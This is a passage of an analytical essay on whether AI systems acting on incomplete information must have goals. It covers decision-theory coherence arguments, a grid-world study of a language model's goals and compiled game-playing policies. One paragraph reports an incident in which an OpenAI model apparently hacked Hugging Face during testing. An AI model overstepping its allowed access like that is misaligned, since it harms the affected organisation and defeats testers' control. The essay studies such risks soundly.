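Both measures need somebody to propose a goal, or at least a range of goals, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which one is right. Theorists have proved that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and even sensible candidate goals are hard to tell apart.

A driverless car that treats a collision as L times as bad as needless braking should brake when the odds that a pedestrian is in its path are greater than 1 to L. If an observer sees it brake at odds of 1 to 100 and carry on at odds of 1 to 2,000, they can conclude that L is between 100 and 2,000, provided the car's estimates are accurate. But a car that estimates the odds correctly and has an L of 1,000 brakes in exactly the same situations as one that halves the true odds and has an L of 2,000. To infer L from the car's braking, the observer would also have to know how the car estimates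 the odds.

The goal that best fits a system's behavior can be the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a windy grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for its actual reward function fell, since more policies do well at an easier task, but its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. Although all the squares in the area gave the same reward, the agent always went to the nearest ones, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

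A related problem is that a subgoal can look like a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. A mouse that presses a lever to get cheese will seem at least as intent on the lever as on the cheese. An experimenter could disconnect the lever to test whether the mouse wants to press it for its own sake, but a mouse that kept pressing might be doing so out of habit.

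Experiments of this kind can in principle identify a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that this requires a system that observes everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an experimenter who is free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

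Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that any goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today or an end to its hunger, and its path through one maze fits all of these. Another reason is that real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and calculating that move soon becomes unmanageable.

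They are equally doubtful that examining a system's internals can reveal its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a goal may depend partly on things outside the system, as when a mouse reliably finds cheese by searching only for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because the classifiers saw only raw weights, while researchers more often examine a network's activity as it runs.

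The objection about finer and coarser descriptions shows that a score always applies to a system together with a description of its goal. But once an observer has fixed the utility function and the setting, how well that function predicts the behaviour is an objective fact, as Dennett insisted about the intentional stance. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some setting, an observer can also test them against each other there, for example by putting out yellow soap as well as cheese and seeing where the mouse goes. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

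Researchers can therefore use the measures to compare several systems on the same goal, compare rival explanations of one system, or check whether retraining has changed a system. A single score is easier to misread. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal, and a high score may be trivial, because every deterministic policy is perfectly directed at performing its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

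### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model moved one square at a time through grids of text symbols, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each of 300 grids 10 times.

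About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Mirroring or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts its moves well, which is enough to attribute an as-if goal to it, although that goal came from the prompt.

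The researchers used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. The probe used to reconstruct the map classified about 70% of squares correctly as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position. Its best guesses for the locations of the goal and the model were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls poorly. On 11 × 11 grids, a simpler, linear probe classified only 39% of squares correctly, compared with 76% for the main probe. Accuracy in reconstructing the map fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

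The maps that the probe recovered may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, which suggests that the model was often trying to reach the goal using a faulty map. But a slightly wrong map will make some bad moves look right by chance, and between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. The recovered maps fitted 82.5% of the model's moves, fewer than the real grids did. The researchers attribute this partly to the probe having to choose a single square for each position when the model's own map was blurred.

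A second probe looked for plans by using the model's activity to predict up to ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction, so information about the general direction might account for part of the result. Still, the activity held some information about moves further ahead.

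On the represented-goal account, the system must also use what it encodes. The researchers tested this by copying in activity from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. Changing one layer never altered the model's move in 456 attempts. Changing all layers at once did, but only at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so this does not isolate a goal. A map that marks the goal square would not be a goal in itself either, because a model instructed to avoid that square would need the same map.

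The researchers also placed keys in some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in these grids were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%), but with about a hundred runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

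Fetching the key to open the door is clearly a subgoal. The model's tendency to move towards the useless key shows that something besides the shortest route influenced its moves. It doesn't show that the model had collecting keys as a goal, and in 83% of the runs without a door it left the key alone. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association learned in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys open doors and stressed that the key must come first. If the model wrongly applied this to every grid, it would have been pursuing the assigned goal but misunderstanding the task. Some pick-ups may also have been accidental, because the model picked up a key automatically when it entered the key's square.

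Further experiments could separate these explanations. If the model stopped being drawn to the key once the prompt said it was useless, a mistaken belief would be the likely cause. If the model kept making longer and longer detours for keys despite knowing that they opened nothing, its behavior would suggest a learned stand-in for the intended goal. Establishing a new final goal would require more evidence, such as the model pursuing keys in quite different settings and giving up the assigned task for them.

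In all these grids the model could see the whole map at every step, so it never had to act on incomplete information, which is the condition the argument is about. The researchers chose this design so that they could calculate the best moves with standard methods and so that memory, changing beliefs and the need to explore would not confuse the results. They had first tried grids in which fog hid each square until the model came within three squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends that had already been revealed, even with more time to reason. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a leading model, avoided the walls but shared the other faults. The models made so many basic errors that the researchers could not tell whether they were failing to pursue the goal or pursuing it badly.

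## Whether rational choice under uncertainty implies a goal

Language models that walk into walls are weak evidence about premise 2, which concerns systems that weigh outcomes *competently*. Decision theorists instead consider an ideal agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Several of their theorems prove that such an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, and some writers on AI risk have inferred that any sufficiently capable machine will pursue a goal.

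### Three theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between *lotteries*, each of which gives every possible outcome a known probability. The theorem involves four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
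- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of Z into both X and Y does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Those numbers are the agent's utility function. For a driverless car, we can set the utility of arriving on time at 1 and the utility of a collision at 0. Suppose the car is indifferent between certainly arriving late and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision and an on-time arrival otherwise. Arriving late must then have a utility of 0.999, so a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. That ratio comes from the preference the car already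 had about the gamble. The theorem lets us describe such preferences compactly. For ten outcomes, ten numbers determine the choice in all 45 pairs and between all lotteries over those outcomes.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem doesn't require known probabilities. It starts from preferences between acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world. If these preferences meet a longer list of conditions, the theorem derives both a utility function and a set of probabilities from them. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads must think rain more likely than not, provided the prize is worth the same to them in rain and in sunshine. When a self-driving car brakes early, its braking alone doesn't reveal whether it overestimates the danger of a collision or gives more weight to avoiding one. An experimenter who could offer the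 car bets could tell which, on the same assumption about the value of prizes.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, developed in the 1940s, comes closest to the situation of a machine acting on incomplete information. An agent receives evidence about the unknown state of the world and then acts, and a *loss function* measures how bad each action is in each state. One policy *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. When the numbers of states, observations and actions are finite, a policy is undominated if and only if it minimises expected loss for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the states.

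In the earlier parked van example, a ball rolls out one time in five if a child is coming and one time in 5,000 if not. Needless braking has a loss of 1, and a collision has a loss of 1,000. There are four simple policies.

| Policy | Expected loss if a child is coming | Expected loss if not | Prior odds of a child at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 1,000 | 0 | Below 1 to 1,000,000 |
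| Brake only if a ball appears | 800 | 0.0002 | From 1 to 1,000,000 up to about 1 to 800 |
| Always brake | 0 | 1 | Above about 1 to 800 |
| Brake only if no ball appears | 200 | 0.9998 | None |

The last policy is dominated. A car that braked on three trips out of four whether or not it saw a ball, and on the fourth braked only if it saw one, would also lose 200 on average if a child was coming, but only about 0.75 if not. Each of the other three policies is best for some range of beliefs.

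But Wald's theorem takes the losses as given. If the loss from a collision were 500 instead of 1,000, the same three policies would be undominated and only the odds in the last column would change. If the losses had the opposite sign, as they would for a car whose maker wanted it to hit people, braking only when there is no ball would be undominated, unlike braking only for a ball. An agent that avoids dominated policies therefore acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs, but its goal is in the loss function, which somebody has to supply before the theorem applies.

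### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The usual reason given for why an agent should satisfy these conditions is that it will otherwise give up things it values for nothing. Suppose a program that books hotels prefers a quiet room to one with a view, a room with a view to a large room, and a large room to a quiet one, and will pay £10 each time to get the room it prefers. It starts with the large room. A clerk sells it the room with a view, then the quiet room, then the large room again. The program now has the room it started with and £30 less, and the clerk can repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

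Writers on AI safety have used such cases to build a general argument, known as the *coherence argument*, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences have the form of expected utility maximisation. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that observers will be able to represent such systems as maximising expected utility. Many writers add that a system of this kind will be goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and perhaps dangerous. Critics have attacked every step of the argument.

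### Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the opening claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention dominated strategies. Wald's does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, since a single loss function ranks everything. Money pump arguments are supposed to provide the missing support, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent behaves, so in Thornley's view their conclusions are not theorems.

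Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Suppose the booking program has no preference between a quiet room at £100 and a large room at £100. If it is indifferent, taking £1 off either price will make it prefer the cheaper room. If it still has no preference after a discount of £1 or even £10, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete.

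The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this too. The program holds the quiet room at £100. The clerk offers the large room at £100, and the program, having no preference, may accept. The clerk then offers the quiet room at £110. The program has no preference between that and the large room either, so it may accept again and end up paying £10 more for the room it started with.

The program may accept, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the program has given up the quiet room at £100, it will refuse the same room at £110 and keep the large one. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards, because it did not prefer the quiet room at £110 to the large one. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against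 its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work out what it would do at each later stage.

Yudkowsky replied beneath Thornley's post that the missing theorem was easy to supply. An agent with circular preferences will pay a penny for each trade until it is back where it began. An agent that cannot compare two goods should not mind if somebody swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete such a circle. Yudkowsky argued that this establishes transitivity and completeness, and that the rest of the proof follows from the complete class theorem.

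Thornley answered that the penny trades show only that preferences must not form a circle, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C, which violates transitivity without creating a circle to exploit. He added that the rule about past choices blocks the swaps. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without fitting the theory. He compared Thornley's reply to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley responded that a rock could count as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete, and offered an agent with a gap like the one between the two hotel rooms, but the two did not settle the matter.

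One of Thornley's conditions is hard to meet for a machine that acts on incomplete information, because such a machine can seldom predict what choices are coming. Suppose that, after the program has given up the quiet room at £100, the hotel unexpectedly raises the price of the large room to £300 and offers the quiet one at £110. Both may now be worse than the room it gave up, and the rule then permits neither. Thornley blames such losses on ignorance rather than on the preferences. This seems fair, because a program with complete preferences that slightly favoured the large room would have suffered the same loss.

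Repeated risks cause more difficulty. Suppose a car's preferences specify only that a collision is between 500 and 5,000 times as bad as needless braking. The car prefers to brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.002, prefers to hold its speed below about 0.0002, and has no preference in between. If it brakes in one street at a probability of 0.0003 and holds its speed in another at 0.0018, doing the reverse would have cut both its expected collisions (from 0.0018 to 0.0003) and its expected needless braking (from 0.9997 to 0.9982). To avoid such choices over many streets, the car must behave as if it had a single threshold, although its preferences don't determine which one. Thornley may well be right that a capable agent's preferences can stay incomplete. But where the same two harms recur and add together, the agent's behaviour will tend to reveal one rate of exchange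 between them anyway. That rate would be a clear case of an unwritten trade-off, because neither the designers nor the car's preferences had fixed it.

In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He aimed to show what rationality requires, not to predict what AI systems will be like. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they lose their support if the case for completeness fails. Thornley grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, could easily end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley mainly disputes that a powerful agent of some other kind would be bound to turn into one.

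### Whether capable agents avoid every loss

An agent might remain capable and keep its incomplete or inconsistent preferences even if they did expose it to losses, as people do. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function allows both choices, because the first requires 0.11 × u(£1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u(£5m) + 0.01 × u(£0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Grace (2021) observes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that humans still have such inconsistencies after hundreds of thousands of years.

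Part of the reason is surely that hardly anyone meets a clerk determined to exploit them. An agent may also notice a weakness and leave it alone because fixing it would be worse than accepting the losses. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because it will avoid exploitation.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if advanced systems avoid dominated strategies and observers can represent them as maximising expected utility, we cannot infer from this whether they have goals, because the same is true of everything.

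Every policy maximises some utility function. One such function awards 1 point at each moment if the agent does what the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Over T moments the policy earns T points, the highest possible total, and any other behaviour earns less. This holds whether the policy belongs to a chess champion or to a robot that twitches on the floor. If the policy is random, the point can go to any action that it might choose.

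This version needs a correction if the agent's actions can end the process. Suppose a delivery robot's policy is to switch itself off at once, which earns 1 point. The robot would earn 9 points if it disobeyed at the first step and then followed the policy for the next nine. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper containing the construction pointed this out under Shah's post. The solution is to award each point only if the *whole* history so far matches the policy. One departure then means 0 at every later step, so the disobedient robot earns nothing. Shah had assumed a process that never ends, in which either version works.

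Under the construction, saying that a policy "maximises some utility function" doesn't help predict anything, because nobody can write down the function without first knowing what the policy does in every situation. On the as-if account, then, the twitching robot has no more of a goal than the bottle cap, even though it maximises its utility function perfectly.

The trick depends on treating histories, including the agent's own actions, as outcomes that can be given points. The theorems do not forbid this. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back, so the airline has not pumped any money out of them. Similarly, the booking program that paid £30 to end up in its first room might have wanted to try all three rooms.

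If outcomes are snapshots of the world, such as which room the program has and how much money is left, going in circles is always a waste. But snapshots leave out much that people want from machines. A passenger cares about how the car drove as well as where it stopped, and users may want an assistant that doesn't lie to them even if the lie would leave no trace. The coherence argument therefore has a problem under either definition of outcomes. If outcomes are rooms and prices, Thornley's booking program is a counterexample, since whether it accepts the quiet room at £110 depends on what it turned down earlier. If outcomes are whole histories, some utility function fits that program, but one can also be found to fit the clerk's victim.

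Shah also argues that the mathematics of uncertainty is unlikely to be what makes a machine pursue a goal. If a machine could perfectly predict the results of each of its actions, independence and continuity would play no role, because they concern probabilities. Only a consistent ranking of outcomes would remain of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Yet people who fear machines with bad goals would have just as much reason to fear this one. Under uncertainty, a machine does need to account for how far apart outcomes are in value, as well as how they rank. A car that can predict with certainty whether a child is coming needs only to rank a collision below a delay, but without that certainty it also needs some equivalent of the figure of 1,000.

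Shah did not claim that anyone would build an intelligent machine that only twitches. A machine could in principle predict the world very well and never use its predictions, but people have no reason to want one. That is a fact about the people who build machines, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice. Shah also expected a machine with an explicit utility function inside it to usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

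Other researchers largely accepted the logic. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested, and later had doubts about the details of the post. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but thought it left out an important connection between coherence and goals. Some defenders of expected utility take the coherence argument to show only that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if it pursues goals and does so well. Shah does not dispute this, but this version of the argument cannot support premise 2 because it already assumes that the agent has a goal.

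### Coherence as a force

Grace replies that the important question is about likelihood, whereas Shah answered one about logical possibility. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more common without ruling any out. And being able to make sense of an agent's actions doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. The program might prefer exactly that sequence. If it instead prefers better memberships and saving money, but weighs the two differently in different comparisons, it has a reason by its own standards to change. If it doesn't change itself, its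 makers have a reason to fix it, and more consistent rivals have an advantage over it.

Grace compares this with two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy sitting together, while the couple in the second cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off.

Grace then argues that this kind of reform usually makes a system more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort working against itself. Before the reform, it is like two drivers who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, and so get less far in any direction than either would alone.

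Thornley's rule weakens this pressure somewhat. A trader could sell Grace's agent a red ball for fifteen blue ones, buy it back for ten and keep the difference. But an agent that follows the rule will refuse to sell, since it has already turned down fifteen blue balls and ten are worse. It therefore avoids the loss without settling on a price of twelve. If it did settle on twelve, nobody would have specified that price, but the agent would still be trading off two things it wanted from the start.

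Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong this force is, and that coherence arguments may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. AI Impacts, a research organisation that also published Grace's essay, states the same limit in its summary *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which says the pressure exists "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". This matters a great deal for premise 2, because a car that stores only the rule "brake above 0.001" has no inner preferences to reconcile. Its makers may decide to replace the rule with a planner, but coherence will not turn the rule into a goal.

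### Training on outcomes

In a later comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that Shah's construction misses how the coherence argument works in practice. Reinforcement learning usually grades results, so an agent that wanders in circles gets a lower score, and training removes the tendency. Almost any ordinary training would therefore remove an unlimited preference for circular trades, though an agent with that preference is possible in theory. As a real example of what such training produces, Yudkowsky cited an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked the AI firm Hugging Face during testing. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) places the incident in July 2026, so the comment was written no earlier than that month.

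Another participant replied by separating two claims. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is that a highly competent agent to which outcomes matter will behave in worrying ways, such as gathering resources. Shah's point was only that the argument needs the first claim and that coherence doesn't imply it. The participant agreed that training on outcomes can make outcomes matter to an agent, and that developers already train models this way. Shah had likewise said that there were good reasons to expect machines with goals, but that those reasons came from how people build and use machines.

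The participants also disagreed about whether competition alone would be enough. One imagined a class of teenagers on a pretend stock market who don't care about the pretend money and trade only to make prices display numbers they find funny. They leave obvious profits for anyone to take, but lose nothing they value. Someone objected that such traders would soon go broke, leaving the market to players who handle money consistently. That describes markets well, but it applies to a machine only if the machine must also earn money to keep running. A program doesn't face that pressure if its owner pays for its electricity whatever it does.

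If training is what makes outcomes matter, the support for premise 2 is empirical and depends on what the training measured. That support is also limited, because developers can train for things other than outcomes. For example, they can reward a model for following a rule at every step, such as never lying to the user. A model that follows this rule even when a lie would get better results puts how it acts ahead of the outcome.

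A good score also does not show what a system has learned to care about. If developers graded the booking program by its users' final bills, it would soon stop paying for pointless swaps. It could learn this by coming to value its users' money or a low figure on the invoice, or it could just acquire a habit of taking the first suitable room and ignoring the clerk.

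## Whether skilled action needs a goal stored inside the system

A program that takes the first suitable hotel room and ignores the clerk can score well by following a fixed routine, but its task is easy. Premise 2 is more plausible for a system that has to gather evidence, weigh it and decide when it has enough. Such tasks have a standard mathematical model, and one textbook example is small enough to solve completely.

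### The tiger problem

The model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
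- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

The agent sees only the observations, not the state. Its task is to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with each reward usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent's belief state gives to s. After action a and observation o, the rules of probability give a new belief state b′:

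b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action led to s′. The factor O adjusts it for what the agent observed, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that keeps its belief state up to date can forget the rest of its history, because remembering it would not improve the agent's choices.

In the tiger problem, an agent faces two closed doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again.

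Opening a door at once is worth (10 − 100)/2, or −45. One growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the agent should listen again. A second growl on the left raises the probability to about 0.97, which makes opening the right-hand door worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, it cancels the first and the probability returns to 0.5. The best action therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

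Waiting for a lead of three would raise the expected reward for opening a door to about 9.4, but it takes longer. An agent that waits for a lead of two needs about 3.7 steps per round and averages a reward of 1.08 per step, after subtracting the penalty for listening. With a lead of three, it needs 5.2 steps and averages 0.98.

A planner works this out while it runs. It stores T, O and R, updates its belief state after every growl, and picks the action that gives the maximum in

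V_t(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V_{t−1}(b′) ]

V_t(b) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from belief b with t steps left, and V_0 is zero. With one step left, the planner opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

Kaelbling and colleagues did the whole calculation in advance and found that, in the endless version of the game, the possible beliefs fall into a few ranges. All beliefs within a range have the same best action, and a given growl moves them all to the same next range. A controller can therefore track the range without storing the probabilities. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the controller needs only five nodes.

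| Node | Action | Next node after a growl on the left | Next node after a growl on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Listen | Left leads by one | Right leads by one |
| Left leads by one | Listen | Left leads by two | Level |
| Right leads by one | Listen | Level | Right leads by two |
| Left leads by two | Open the right-hand door | Level | Level |
| Right leads by two | Open the left-hand door | Level | Level |

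Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman drew the same graph in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* and noted that an agent following it no longer needs the component that calculates beliefs. The agent doesn't need the rewards either. The figures 10, 100 and 0.85 appear nowhere in the graph, and no part of it compares outcomes. Yet the agent gives up reward to listen when it needs information, handles conflicting evidence and stops listening at the right moment, and no planner could do better at this game.

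So on the represented-goal account, premise 2 fails even for a system that acts as well as possible on incomplete information. The controller does have an as-if goal of getting the reward and avoiding the tiger.

### A more dangerous tiger

If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening a door with a lead of two has an expected reward of about −20.5. The controller still opens one at that lead, and loses about 23 per round once the penalties for listening are included. It would lose less by listening forever. The expected reward for opening a door is about +4.5 with a lead of three and about +9.0 with a lead of four. Over many rounds, waiting for a lead of four is best. A planner can work this out after a change to just one number in its reward function.

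But somebody has to supply the new cost, just as somebody has to supply the new winning condition in noughts and crosses. Whoever compiled the controller can also compile another for that cost. The planner's only advantage is that it does the recalculation itself.

Cassandra and colleagues found that as the tiger becomes less dangerous, the best policy is at first to listen once before choosing, and eventually not to listen at all. The table lists the best policy for each range of penalties, assuming that performance means average reward per step and the other figures stay the same.

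| Cost of meeting the tiger | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below about 3 | Open a door at once |
| About 3 to 28 | Wait for a lead of one |
| About 28 to 114 | Wait for a lead of two |
| About 114 to 500 | Wait for a lead of three |
| About 500 to 2,300 | Wait for a lead of four |

The five-node controller waits for a lead of two, a number that depends on both what the designers cared about and what they believed. A defender of premise 2 might argue that this number encodes a goal, but no part of the controller represents the designers' preferences or their beliefs alone. An observer who knew everything else about the game could conclude from the number only that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is between 28 and 114. The number also changes with the agent's hearing. Kaelbling and colleagues calculated that if growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, the agent should wait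 for a lead of five, even though the penalty is still 100.

An engineer could also store the whole table and add a dial that sets the penalty for the tiger, much like the noughts-and-crosses table with a section for each set of rules. The device would then adapt to a new penalty without predicting or scoring anything while it runs. The dial's setting would represent the penalty, as a thermostat's setting represents a target temperature, and a person would have chosen that setting.

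### The size of a compiled policy

In principle, a compiled policy can copy any planner. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that every policy can be written as a graph like the tiger controller, though the graph may be infinite. If a policy acts differently after every possible history, its graph is a tree with a branch for each history. With two possible growls at each step, there are over a million histories after 20 steps. The tiger controller stays small because most of these histories call for the same action. Other problems need larger graphs, and for some that never end, no finite graph is optimal because the agent would have to count without limit.

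A defender of premise 2 can therefore argue from limited storage instead of logic. Perhaps a real machine that faces a large enough problem has room to store a goal and a planner but not all the answers.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that their method became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can compile controllers for far larger problems. The program simulates many possible runs and builds a graph from them, merging situations that lead to nearly the same belief state into one node. The finished controller needs no further computation, and on the hardest test problems it earned about as much reward as leading planners that calculate during the run. The paper recommends such controllers for machines with little time or energy to spare, and adds that people can check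 the policy before using it.

Poker shows how well a program can play from a stored strategy. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and the bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 319 trillion decision points. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues ran a program against itself on 200 computers for 68.5 days. At each decision point, the program kept a running total of each action's *regret*, which measures how much more the action would have won than the program's actual strategy did. It then chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to those totals. Against the final strategy, even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the basic stake per game on average. Someone who played perfectly for 12 hours a day over 70 years still could not be confident of having found a weakness.

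The poker program Cepheus plays by looking up how often to fold, call or raise in 10.9 terabytes of stored data, without any planning during play. The stored numbers are regrets, so they still reflect past scoring. But an engineer could convert them into probabilities and delete the originals, and the program would play exactly as before.

Bowling and colleagues (2017) report in an extended version of the paper that members of the public later played Cepheus online. Even the most successful fifth of the regular players lost an average of 87 thousandths of the basic stake per game to it. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 thousandths per game from a weaker opponent.

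When players can choose the size of their bets, the game becomes much larger, and the successful programs calculate during play. Libratus, which beat top players in 2017, combined this with a stored strategy. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), it used the stored strategy in the first half of the game, where calculating during play required too much computation, and worked out a finer one as the game went on. Producing the stored strategy alone took millions of hours of processor time. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that works out a new strategy each time it has to act, uses it only for that action, and never keeps a strategy for the whole game.

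Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, is even larger, with over 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Before each move, one network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. Another network plays out candidate moves against each possibility and estimates the chance of winning from there. The program then shifts its choice towards the moves that did best.

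Ataraxos has a goal on the represented-goal account, because its estimates of winning guide its moves, and its designers gave it that goal. But it is a planner only once play begins. During setup it acts as a compiled policy, sampling the arrangement of its 40 pieces directly from a trained network without any search.

It is less clear whether Stratego requires a planner. An earlier and far more expensive project trained a program by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the game for planning, and the best human players remained stronger. But Sokota and colleagues also improved the training, so comparing the two programs does not show how much the search contributed.

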